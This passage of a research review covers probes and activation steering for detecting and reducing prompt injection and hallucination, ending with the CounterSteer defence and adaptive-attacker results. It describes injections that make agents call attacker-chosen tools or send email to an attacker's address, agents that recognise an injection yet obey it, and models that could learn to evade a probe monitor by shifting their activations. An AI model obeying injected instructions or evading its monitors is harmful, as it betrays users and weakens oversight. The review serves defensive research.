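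Researchers can also train probes directly on whether the model complies with an injection. Gupta and Tembey describe BASIS, a 2026 system by Qin and colleagues with one probe for whether an attack is present and another for whether it works. The first probe separated attacked from clean prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would work was only 0.707, against an average of 0.953 for the probe trained on that outcome. Success seems harder to predict in multi-turn tasks, perhaps because it often depends on later turns. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues got 0.959 to 0.976 for detecting exposure to an injection but 0.825 to 0.891 for predicting eventual success.

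### Recognising an attack and obeying it anyway

Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and their probe had correctly flagged it. They asked another language model to sort the turns into three groups based on the agent's written reasoning and next action.

In 47.0% of the turns, the agent mentioned the risk in its reasoning but still took a non-defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. In the remaining 22.1%, the agent decided to resist and its action was safe.

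Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. The 47.0% is good evidence for it, because there the recognition is in writing. The 30.9% is weaker evidence, because the probe learned to detect that an injection was present, and the activations may have represented the instruction without representing it as dangerous. The 30.9% still shows an advantage of reading activations, since a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning would have found nothing in those turns.

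The percentages shouldn't be applied to other models. Qwen3-8B is a small model from April 2025, and the turns come from the hardest settings in two task suites. Across the full set of AgentDojo runs, attacks succeeded in 24.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained an injection, compared with 0.4% for the much larger GLM-5.2. A non-defensive action also didn't always lead to a successful attack. Of the turns from runs where the attack eventually failed, the judge put fewer than half in the safe group.

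To find out what the probes were detecting, Dong and colleagues tested 128 short statements on each of the eight models. They measured how strongly the model agreed with each statement, and whether that agreement followed the probe's score and predicted exposure. The statement "Prompt-injection risk is present" never ranked first and ranked as low as 87th. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For the three models that attacks hijacked least often, the best match was about injected instructions affecting the model's own next step.

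The more resistant models may therefore represent the injection in connection with their next action, while the others mainly represent its presence. This would help explain the gap, but the evidence is a correlation across eight models that differ in many other ways.

It is also unclear at what stage of training the signal arises. Dong and colleagues found it in two Qwen base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. They conclude that assistant training fails to connect existing knowledge to safe actions. But Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and took this to mean that assistant training is essential. The two studies used different models, data and prompt formats, so either account could be right for the models it covers.

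### Banners, lengths and other shortcuts

A presence probe can score almost perfectly without detecting an instruction. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), by Li, Fan and Zhuang, tested a probe on an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The probe separated screens with a visible injected overlay from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC fell to 0.489, about chance, when it had to separate real injections from scrambled controls. The scrambled controls scored higher on average than the real attacks, 0.997 against 0.966.

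*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* (2026) describes a probe that had learned to detect whether something was on the screen, regardless of what it said. The paper attributes this to the label, which only marked whether a place for an injection was present. It also reports that a baseline using four metadata values and no activations reached the maximum score on part of the test. In a summary of this work, Gupta and Tembey list length and position among the shortcuts that could explain such a score.

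Dong and colleagues reply that this study used only 80 agent runs. In their own experiments, a probe with little training data did much better on its training set than in new settings, and the difference shrank as they added data. This suggests that more data helps with accidental quirks, but more data from one benchmark can't remove a quirk that all its injections share. If every planted instruction addresses the assistant and no clean tool result does, the probe can learn to detect text that addresses the assistant. Clean tool results that contain harmless instructions would test for this.

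Mixing many datasets also lets a probe score well by recognising which dataset an example came from. If all the benign examples were old corporate emails and all the attacks came from a hacking contest, a probe that recognised corporate email would get a perfect score without learning anything about attacks.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. Researchers usually train on part of every dataset and test on the rest. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out.

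The AUROC of the probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results on some datasets were far worse than the average, and accuracy on one evenly balanced set fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

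A badly placed threshold may cause part of these drops in accuracy. A probe can score attacks higher than benign prompts and still score all the attacks below a threshold of 0.5. Developers can't easily avoid this problem, because they have to set the threshold before seeing the new kind of attack.

A classifier that read the same activations named the right dataset 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried removing this information by projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on a set of injected emails and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

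Even with these losses, the probe did better than some alternatives that read only text. At a false positive rate of 3.5% on benign prompts, it caught 68.2% of indirect injections from datasets it wasn't trained on, while Llama-3.1-8B itself caught 46.0% at the same rate when asked to judge the text. That model is a weak judge by current standards, so a stronger one might beat the probe. Since attacks are rare in ordinary use, a 3.5% false positive rate would still produce far more false alarms than real ones.

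Small changes in writing can also make a probe that reads a single token less accurate. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi) added about three common typos to each message without materially changing its meaning or the model's response. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of malicious prompts that a prompt-injection probe caught fell by 12.0 percentage points. Combining readings from several positions kept the loss to 0.5 points or less when the typos were close together, but only partly reduced it when they were spread through the message. Real emails often contain typos, so this loss can occur even when an attacker doesn't know about the probe.

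## Steering and training experiments on hallucination

A probe that detects false answers also provides a candidate direction for steering the model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt at this, and used LLaMA-7B, a small open model from that year. Newer models have long surpassed LLaMA-7B, but later studies still use much the same method and raise the same questions about what the evaluation score measures.

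### Inference-Time Intervention

Each attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs, and trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token. Many heads carried almost no signal, while the best one classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. They ranked the heads by accuracy and edited only the best ones (48 in the setting they chose). For each of these, the edit is

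$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $a$ is the head's output, $\theta$ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the dose. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 20, the output moves by 2. The software repeats this for every token the model writes.

Steering along the difference between averages at a strength of 20 raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. A random direction reached only 31.2% at its own best strength, so the choice of direction mattered. The probe's learned direction reached 34.8%, an early example of a direction that is good for detection but mediocre for steering.

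The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss on web pages from 2.16 to 2.41. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, perplexity rose by 28%, from about 8.7 to 11.1.

Dodging questions explains little of the model's gain in truthfulness. The share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 45.1%, while the share of informative answers fell only from about 97% to 94%. The informative share is calculated by dividing the main score, which is the product of the two shares, by the share of true answers. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, the same calculation gives a larger fall, from 93% to 84%. Stronger steering also produced more answers of "I have no comment".

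A stronger objection is that prompting worked better than steering. When Li and colleagues used the same 5% of the questions for each method, steering scored 43.5%, and prompting with those questions and their answers scored 49.5%. Combining the two scored 51.4%. The model evidently had much of the knowledge already, and a few examples in the prompt elicited it at least as well as editing 48 attention heads did.

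The same edit also raised accuracy slightly on other datasets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But these tests measured how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4. They don't show that the model wrote fewer false answers when generating its own.

### How a model decides whether to answer

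In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question, which is narrower than the general signal of truth that Li and colleagues looked for.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each dictionary direction they then computed

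$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities in each group on which the direction is active. A direction that is active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. To avoid picking up something specific to films, say, they chose the direction whose worst score across the four types was highest, and repeated the search with the signs reversed to find a known-entity direction. The known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity one on "Michael Joordan".

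Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one example the model invented an answer about a made-up athlete it had previously declined to discuss. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, it declined much less often.

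The added vector was very large, about twice as long as the activation itself, so Ferrando and colleagues compared its effect with that of ten random dictionary directions added at the same strength. They conclude that the entity directions have a causal role in refusal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the unknown-entity direction also made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player, which is an obvious drawback of the method.

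The unknown-entity direction seems to affect recall as well as whether the model answers. Certain attention heads move facts about an entity to the position where the model writes its answer. Adding the direction made these heads attend less to the entity's name, even for known entities. An edit meant only to make the model more cautious could therefore also make it worse at recalling facts.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude declines to answer by default. They traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a group of "can't answer" features (internal directions with a recognisable meaning) that appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for known entities and known answers suppress them. "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity features, so the model names his sport. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the "can't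 answer" features stay active and the model apologises.

Switching on the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Switching them off for Jordan sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it decline to answer the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to use strong interventions compared with the features' normal activity, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

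The most useful case for control is a hallucination that occurred without any edit to the model's internals. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, although it couldn't reliably name one of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper.

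A toy example shows why this is hard to turn into a general fix. Suppose the tendency to decline starts at 5, the known-entity signal subtracts from it, and the model declines when the result is above 2. The signal is 0 for Batkin, so the model declines. It is 6 for Jordan and 4 for Karpathy, so the model answers both questions. Weakening every signal by 2 raises the result to 1 for Jordan and 3 for Karpathy, so the model still answers the Jordan question but correctly declines the Karpathy one. But it also declines to name the sport of a minor player whose signal was 4, even though it could have answered correctly. The edit can't be more precise than the signal, and recognising a name only roughly predicts whether the model can answer a particular question about it.

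### Hallucination neurons

A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's MLPs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether a small set of neurons could predict hallucination. They measured each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds, divided by the length of its layer's whole output. They trained a classifier on these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights, those whose larger contributions predicted a false answer.

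Each classifier usually used less than 0.1% of the model's neurons. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. But on questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 in six models. Across four benchmarks, higher factors generally made the models accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in when a user challenged a correct answer, and comply with harmful requests more often. Lower factors generally made these behaviors less common. The effect didn't change smoothly with the factor in every model, and smaller models reacted more strongly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode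 over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they seem to want.

This account of why models guess is attractive, but it is only indirect evidence about invented facts. The false-premise test comes closest to testing for these, since a model that describes a cat's feathers is making something up. In the misleading-passage test, a lower score counts as an improvement because the passages are wrong. An assistant that summarises documents should follow them, so the same edit could make its summaries less faithful.

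In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for "hallucination neurons" in two 4-billion-parameter models and found that the neurons could still be used to detect hallucinations. Setting the neurons to zero made both models slightly less accurate. In Gemma 3 4B, where they zeroed nine neurons, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%.

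Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, since both changes were statistically significant. They may be right, but it isn't the effect a developer wants. Editing random neurons also lowered the TriviaQA result, to 48.2%, so perhaps only one of the 2.4 points is specific to the chosen neurons.

The scoring may explain the drop in accuracy, because the judge marked every explicit refusal as incorrect. If suppressing the neurons made Gemma less compliant, it may have answered "I don't know" more often, including on some questions it would otherwise have got right. Accuracy would then fall even if Gemma gave fewer false answers. Counting correct, false and declined answers separately would show whether this happened.

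The study also weakens the idea that these particular neurons are special. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately. If two neurons carry the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one of them arbitrarily, and zeroing that one leaves the other in place. This redundancy could explain why editing a handful of neurons has such small effects.

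### A direction for making things up

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) treated hallucination as a character trait, alongside sycophancy and malice. They had a model answer questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Subtracting the resulting vector from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while they wrote answers reduced the trait, as scored by another language model, but subtracting larger multiples of it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test.

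The vector comes from comparing a model told to invent things with one told to be honest about its limits, so it probably represents how readily the model invents things. It is therefore a reasonable tool when a model has started to invent things more readily. But like any fixed vector, it can be selective only if the model's activations already differ between questions the model can and can't answer.

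Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose a geometric account in which hallucination is a kind of trap. They define a centre $\mu^{(\ell)}$ at each layer as the average activation on uninformative inputs such as "Hello". A layer contracts towards the centre if, for some $\alpha < 1$,

$$\|f_\ell(h) - \mu^{(\ell+1)}\| \le \alpha\,\|h - \mu^{(\ell)}\|$$

where $f_\ell$ is the layer's computation. With $\alpha = 0.8$, five such layers shrink the distance to the centre to about a third of what it was. The details of the question fade, and the model produces something fluent and generic. If this is right, an edit has to push the activation out of the trap altogether, because the layers would also shrink any smaller push.

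The proof that such traps form is weaker than the definition. It needs $\alpha = L_N(1 + L_A + L_F)$ to be below 1, where the three constants limit how much normalisation, attention and the MLP can stretch differences. But Cherukuri and Varshney assume only that $L_N$ is below 1 and the other two are finite. If $L_N$ is 0.9 and $L_A$ and $L_F$ are both 0.2, $\alpha$ is 1.26 and the layer may not contract.

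One steering method takes the difference between the average activations for factual and hallucinated answers and adds it to the model's activations, adding more when an activation's position suggests a higher risk of hallucination. This reportedly reduced hallucination in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Pushing factual activations towards the hallucination average raised the probability of hallucination more than pushing them in a random or perpendicular direction did.

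The problem is that the probability came from their own classifier, which reads the model's activations. Moving an activation towards the average of the hallucinated class will raise such a classifier's score almost automatically, whatever happens to the text. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to anything the classifier uses, so moving along it will barely change the score. The controls would come out this way even if the edit had no effect on the answers. The experiments didn't include a check of the written answers by a person or program that doesn't read the activations. The tests that edited the model during generation also used only five prompts.

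### Two negative results

Two other 2026 studies did check the answers and found no useful effect. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 TriviaQA questions and computed the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added this difference to the activations at one layer and one position, just before the model began to answer. They tried three positive and three negative strengths and counted how many wrong answers became right.

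The correction rate was 0% in all 42 combinations of model and dose. Editing the final layer instead did not change the rate, nor did letting the models sample their answers rather than always choose the likeliest token.

The finding that steering corrected no answers is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 of the 500 questions wrong. Some of those were presumably close calls, and random sampling alone would probably correct a few of them, with or without steering. The edit might have barely affected the output, or the test might have been faulty. Testing random directions at the same strengths and counting how many answers changed at all would help rule out these possibilities.

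The directions were also weak, since the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.583 and 0.726. Roy and colleagues counted only new correct answers, so an edit that made Qwen say "I don't know" instead of a false name would still have scored 0%. Six of the seven models had not been trained as assistants, so they had probably never learned to decline. The study is decent evidence that a single push along a weak probe direction doesn't supply missing facts, but little evidence about whether steering can produce well-placed refusals.

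*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is the better-controlled study. It tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of medical questions. Its probes read the activations at the end of the prompt and had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. A probe on 500 random neurons from the best layer did almost as well as one on selected neurons (0.807 against 0.808 in BioMistral-7B), so there was little sign that the selected neurons were special.

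They then steered in three ways: by editing the neurons that contributed most, by moving along the main axis of variation, and by adding the difference between the averages for wrong and right answers. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero. Editing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering showed no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

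Some of those 16 tests had little chance of detecting an advantage from targeted steering. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 wrong answers on one dataset, so the fifth of the data held back for testing contained about 18 wrong answers. Vankadaru and colleagues point this out and rely on the datasets with more errors, where targeted steering still showed no advantage.

They also argue that the edits weren't simply too weak, because making them stronger didn't change how often the models were right. This argument is less convincing, since even the selected neurons moved the output by only about one percentage point, and accuracy would also stay flat if every strength they tested was too low. As they acknowledge, the limits they found are narrower than the title suggests. They edited mainly one layer, and editing several might work better against a signal spread over hundreds of neurons.

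### Three outcomes that share a name

These results look contradictory partly because "reducing hallucination" can refer to three different changes. A model may decline more questions, make better use of facts it has stored, or replace a false belief with a true one.

| Study | Main result | What the score can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | True and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 42.3% | Mostly better use of stored knowledge |
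| Ferrando and colleagues | Nearly 100% refusal on unknown entities | More refusals |
| Gao and colleagues | Compliance generally rose and fell with the dose | Willingness to go along with the user |
| Cavus and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points | Correct answers only, with refusals marked wrong |
| Roy and colleagues | No wrong answer became right | New correct answers only |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | No significant advantage over controls | New correct answers, mostly on exam questions |

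Refusals are the easiest to produce, because an edit only has to push an existing mechanism past a threshold. The strongest causal results in the table are of this kind. The difficulty is to make the model decline the right questions, and Huang sets out the quantities needed to check this. If $C$ is coverage and $R_{\text{sel}}$ is the error rate among the questions the model answers, then the rate of false answers per question asked is

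$$R_{\text{joint}} = C \times R_{\text{sel}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 falsely. If an edit makes it decline 30 at random, it will give about 42 correct answers and 28 false ones. False answers fall by 30%, but $R_{\text{sel}}$ is still 40%. If a second edit instead removes 20 false answers and 10 correct ones, $R_{\text{sel}}$ falls to 20 out of 70, or about 29%. Only the second edit uses a signal about which answers are likely to be false. It still loses 10 correct answers, and whether that is acceptable depends on the use.

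Getting a model to use its stored knowledge better is harder, because the edit has to bring out a different fact for each question. A fixed vector can help only if many failures share a cause. TruthfulQA may be unusually favourable, because the model has probably stored the corrections along with the myths, and steering it away from repeating what people say could help with many questions. That would also explain why a few examples in the prompt worked so well. When a model confuses two minor battles, the error has no such shared cause. Ruscio and Thompson recovered many correct first tokens in cases like this, but their edit used the correct answer to each question.

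A combined score does not always show which of these changes occurred. Huang cites a method that compares the predictions of earlier and later layers, tested on TruthfulQA with the larger LLaMA-33B. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the model gave more false answers despite its better combined score.

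No study in the table corrects a false belief in the strict sense, which would mean getting a model that has learned only the wrong date to give the right one. Steering can't be expected to supply a date the model never stored. Getting the model to refuse is also difficult, because the entity is familiar and the known-entity signal is presumably on. Correcting errors of this kind requires an outside source.

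The negative studies are weaker evidence against steering than their titles suggest. Roy and colleagues and Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether steering could produce new correct answers on trivia or medical exams, which theory gives little reason to expect from a fixed vector. The positive studies mostly changed how often models declined or complied. The evidence fits the modest view that steering can change how readily a model answers and sometimes elicits knowledge that a good prompt would also elicit.

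### Building the edit into the weights

Steering normally needs extra software that edits the activations during every reply. Li and colleagues note that their edit always adds the same vector at a given layer, so a developer can instead add it permanently to that layer's bias, a constant the layer already adds. The model then runs at its usual speed, but it applies the edit to every request, including requests for poems and computer code.

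CASAL, which Yang, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (2025), makes the built-in change depend on the question. The method first sorts questions by whether the model can answer them. It steers the model's activations towards answering for known questions and towards declining for unknown ones, then trains a small part of one layer to produce the steered activations by itself. Yang and colleagues report 30–40% less hallucination on several sets of short factual questions, using far less data and computing power than standard fine-tuning.

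Unlike a fixed vector, the trained layer can learn to tell the two groups apart. In the toy case above, it could make the model more likely to decline questions about Karpathy's papers without affecting those about the minor player, provided that the activations differ somewhere. The result is still more "I don't know" responses, so the 30–40% needs to be read together with the number of correct answers lost.

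Chen and colleagues also used their persona vectors during training. Fine-tuning on flawed data can make a model more inclined to invent things. To limit this, they added the hallucination vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, there was less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, so the finished model picked up less of it. This harmed general ability less than subtracting the vector after fine-tuning. The method limits the hallucination that fine-tuning adds, but doesn't remove hallucinations the model already had.

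### Rewarding a model with a probe

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning, using probe readings as the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and training reinforces those that score well. Here, probes pick out claims in the model's answer that are probably false. The model then learns to withdraw or correct those claims, and probes score its attempts. A probe gives a score almost at once, whereas checking every claim with a web search would be slow and expensive.

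Prasad and colleagues report that the resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original and kept its performance on standard benchmarks. They measured this with the probes still running alongside the trained model, so the figure combines the effects of training and of monitoring at answer time. The result is among the most promising in this area, partly because the model can correct one claim and keep the rest of a long answer.

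Training on a probe carries a risk that steering doesn't, because it can reward the model for changing its activations without changing its text. Suppose the probe reads one coordinate of the activation, which averages 3 for false claims and 1 for true ones. Training that moved the coordinate to 1 for all claims would earn the same reward as training that made the model state fewer false claims.

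A partial safeguard is to compute the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's text. The new model then can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, because the probe never reads them. It can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misjudges, for instance by making its claims vaguer. The final error count therefore has to come from a method that wasn't used in the reward, such as a search-based check of each claim.

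Retesting the probe after training is also useful, but a lower catch rate doesn't prove that the model has learned to evade it. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the probe catches 70. If training removes 63 of those 70 and none of the others, 37 false claims remain, and the probe catches only 7 of them. Its catch rate has dropped from 70% to 19% even though the representation hasn't changed. The remaining errors are mostly ones the probe could never detect, including falsehoods the model learned as facts. To check for evasion, a researcher can run the old probe on activations from the model before and after training, using the same true and false statements, and compare how well it separates them.

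## Steering experiments on prompt injection

Prompt injection may be an easier target for steering than hallucination. An edit only has to weaken the model's tendency to obey certain text, not supply a missing fact, and the software that assembles the prompt can already identify which text came from outside. The most detailed evidence comes from *CounterSteer*, in which Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft fitted a steering vector to each of five open models with 8 billion to about 106 billion parameters.

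The attacker in these experiments controls only what tools return, such as emails and web pages, and has two possible goals. In a tool hijack, the assistant calls a tool the attacker chose, for instance by sending an email when the user only asked for a summary. In parameter manipulation, the assistant calls the right tool with an argument the attacker chose, for instance by sending the email the user wanted, but to the attacker's address.

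### How CounterSteer finds and applies its vector

The method has five steps. The first is to collect pairs of episodes that match except that the model follows an injected instruction in one and not in the other. Across pairs, the instructions vary in their claimed authority, whose voice they are written in, the action requested, and whether the user has authorised them.

To keep the topic out of the vector, Russinovich averages the activations over the injected tokens and subtracts the mean of each group of episodes that share the same source material. Suppose that, along some direction, the averages are 10 for followed instructions and 8 for resisted ones in a travel task, but 4 and 2 in a banking task. The tasks differ by 6, while followed and resisted instructions differ by only 2. Subtracting each task's mean leaves 1 and −1 in both tasks.

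The second step computes the usual difference-in-means direction at each layer, pointing from resisted instructions to followed ones.

The third step screens the candidate directions with two checks. A good direction should be similar when fitted on separate parts of the data, and it should still separate followed instructions from resisted ones at a level of claimed authority absent from the fitting data. These checks only rank the candidates. The direction for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, was inconsistent across parts of the data (a cosine of 0.31–0.33, against a reference value of 0.70) but passed the later tests.

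The fourth step is a causal test in both directions. Subtracting the vector must make the model obey injections less often, adding it must make the model obey them more often, and the model must keep acting on its tasks in both cases. Adding the vector is especially informative because almost any large disturbance might break an attack, but few would make a model more likely to obey one. Adding it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% in GLM-4.5-Air, while random vectors of the same size never raised it. In Gemma-4-31B, attacks already succeeded every time, so the rate could not increase.

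The fifth step refits the direction on the wider set of examples and deploys it. During prefill, at a few chosen layers, the software changes the activation of every token in a tool result to

$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma d}{\|h - \alpha\sigma d\|}$$

where $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitting examples along it, and $\alpha$ is the dose. The fraction rescales the result to the activation's original length. In gpt-oss-20b, the dose is 8.06 at layers 12, 16 and 20. That is a very large push compared with how much activations normally vary along this direction. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own words stay unedited, although the model attends to the edited cache as it writes. The edit added no measurable delay.

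### Why there is no detection decision to evade

A defence that switches on only when a probe detects an injection gives no protection if the probe misses one. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an attack that scores 0.45 gets through. An attacker can therefore try to lower the score while keeping the instruction effective. CounterSteer subtracts the same vector from every tool result, whether or not it contains an attack, so nothing an attacker writes there can switch it off. However, it depends on the software marking tool results correctly, and it does not steer text that a user pastes from a poisoned web page.

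An attacker can still look for instructions that work despite the edit. Suppose a model obeys an injected instruction when its activation measures more than 2 along the direction, and the edit lowers every measurement by 8. An attack that measures 9 drops to 1 and fails, but one that measures 11 drops to 3 and succeeds. Attacks that influence the model by another route don't depend on this measurement, and these turned out to be the main weakness.

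An edit that is always on also applies to harmless tool results, so the user bears the defence's side effects on every request that uses a tool.

### Results on five models

The table gives attack success without and with the defence. The single-turn tests use tool logs and web pages with planted instructions. The AgentDojo column covers a fixed sample of 180 of the benchmark's security cases. Benign utility is a percentage of the same model's utility on AgentDojo without the defence.

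| Model | Single-turn attack success | AgentDojo attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% → 0–17.3% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% → 0–3.8% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% → 1.9% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 3.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

These effects are large, and the scoring is sound. A program, not a language model, decided whether each attack had worked, and Russinovich ran each held-out test only once. Another version of the defence halved attack success on one development set, from 12.6% to 6.3%, but it was never deployed because it did worse on held-out cases, where four of 24 attacks succeeded, compared with one for the chosen version.

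The table leaves out some less favourable results. In a multi-turn test of tool hijacking on GLM-4.5-Air, attack success fell only from 94.8% to 78.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, no dose gave a workable defence against parameter manipulation, because one test needed a dose that badly damaged the model's ordinary work and in another no dose was good enough. Llama completed only 13 to 15 of 56 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, so there was little usefulness for the edit to harm.

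The main result holds on AgentDyn, a harder set of agent tasks. Attack success there fell from 39.3% to 3.1% on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2% to 2.1% on Qwen3-30B. On GLM-4.5-Air it fell from 15.6% to 6.7%, but benign utility was only 78.8%.

It is less certain how much of the reduction depends on this particular vector. With random vectors of the same size, attack success ranged from 0% to 47.7% on the data used for fitting, so adding an arbitrary vector can stop many attacks. On other data, 2.6% of attacks succeeded with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a matched random one, but with only six random vectors to compare against, this difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.125$). The upward half of the causal test is therefore better evidence that the vector is related to obedience.

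### What the edit costs

gpt-oss-20b sometimes writes unusual spaces and dashes, which cause AgentDojo's checker to mark otherwise correct answers wrong. The 94.4% benign utility for this model includes a correction for these errors, and without it benign utility is 85.2%. The correction is fair for an assistant that writes to people, because a person would accept these answers, but another program reading the output might fail as the checker did.

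The edit does more harm when the model has to reason about the edited text itself. Russinovich placed standard test questions inside tool results for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed at 91.2%, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 70.2%. MMLU accuracy did not fall when the right answer was the first option, but it fell by 9 to 12 percentage points when the right answer came later. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, the score fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. Some of that drop is intended, since these instructions were inside text that the model is supposed to treat as data. The MMLU result is more worrying for an assistant that compares products or candidates on a web page.

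The defence also made summaries slightly worse. A language model judged whether replies written with the defence on were equivalent to the undefended model's. Many weren't, but many replies from rerunning the undefended model weren't either, because wording varies between runs. Compared with those reruns, the defence lowered the share of equivalent replies by about 7 to 9 percentage points.

A smaller dose preserves more benign utility but gives weaker protection. On Qwen3-30B, a dose of 12 left attack success at 9.4% in one run and lowered benign utility by 5.4 points. A dose of 14 cut attack success to 3.3% but lowered benign utility by 19.6 points. Finding a cleaner direction may not help much, because much of the harm seems to come from the size of the vector. In an early run on gpt-oss-20b, the fitted vector lowered utility by 14.5 points, while two random vectors of the same size lowered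 it by 21.8 and 27.3 points.

### Attackers who know about the defence

AutoDojo is an automated attacker that keeps revising its injections against the running, defended assistant. After six rounds, it succeeded 67.3% of the time on gpt-oss-20b without the defence and 17.5% with it. On Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73.0% and 18.8%. With the defence on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time, so six rounds of revision added little.

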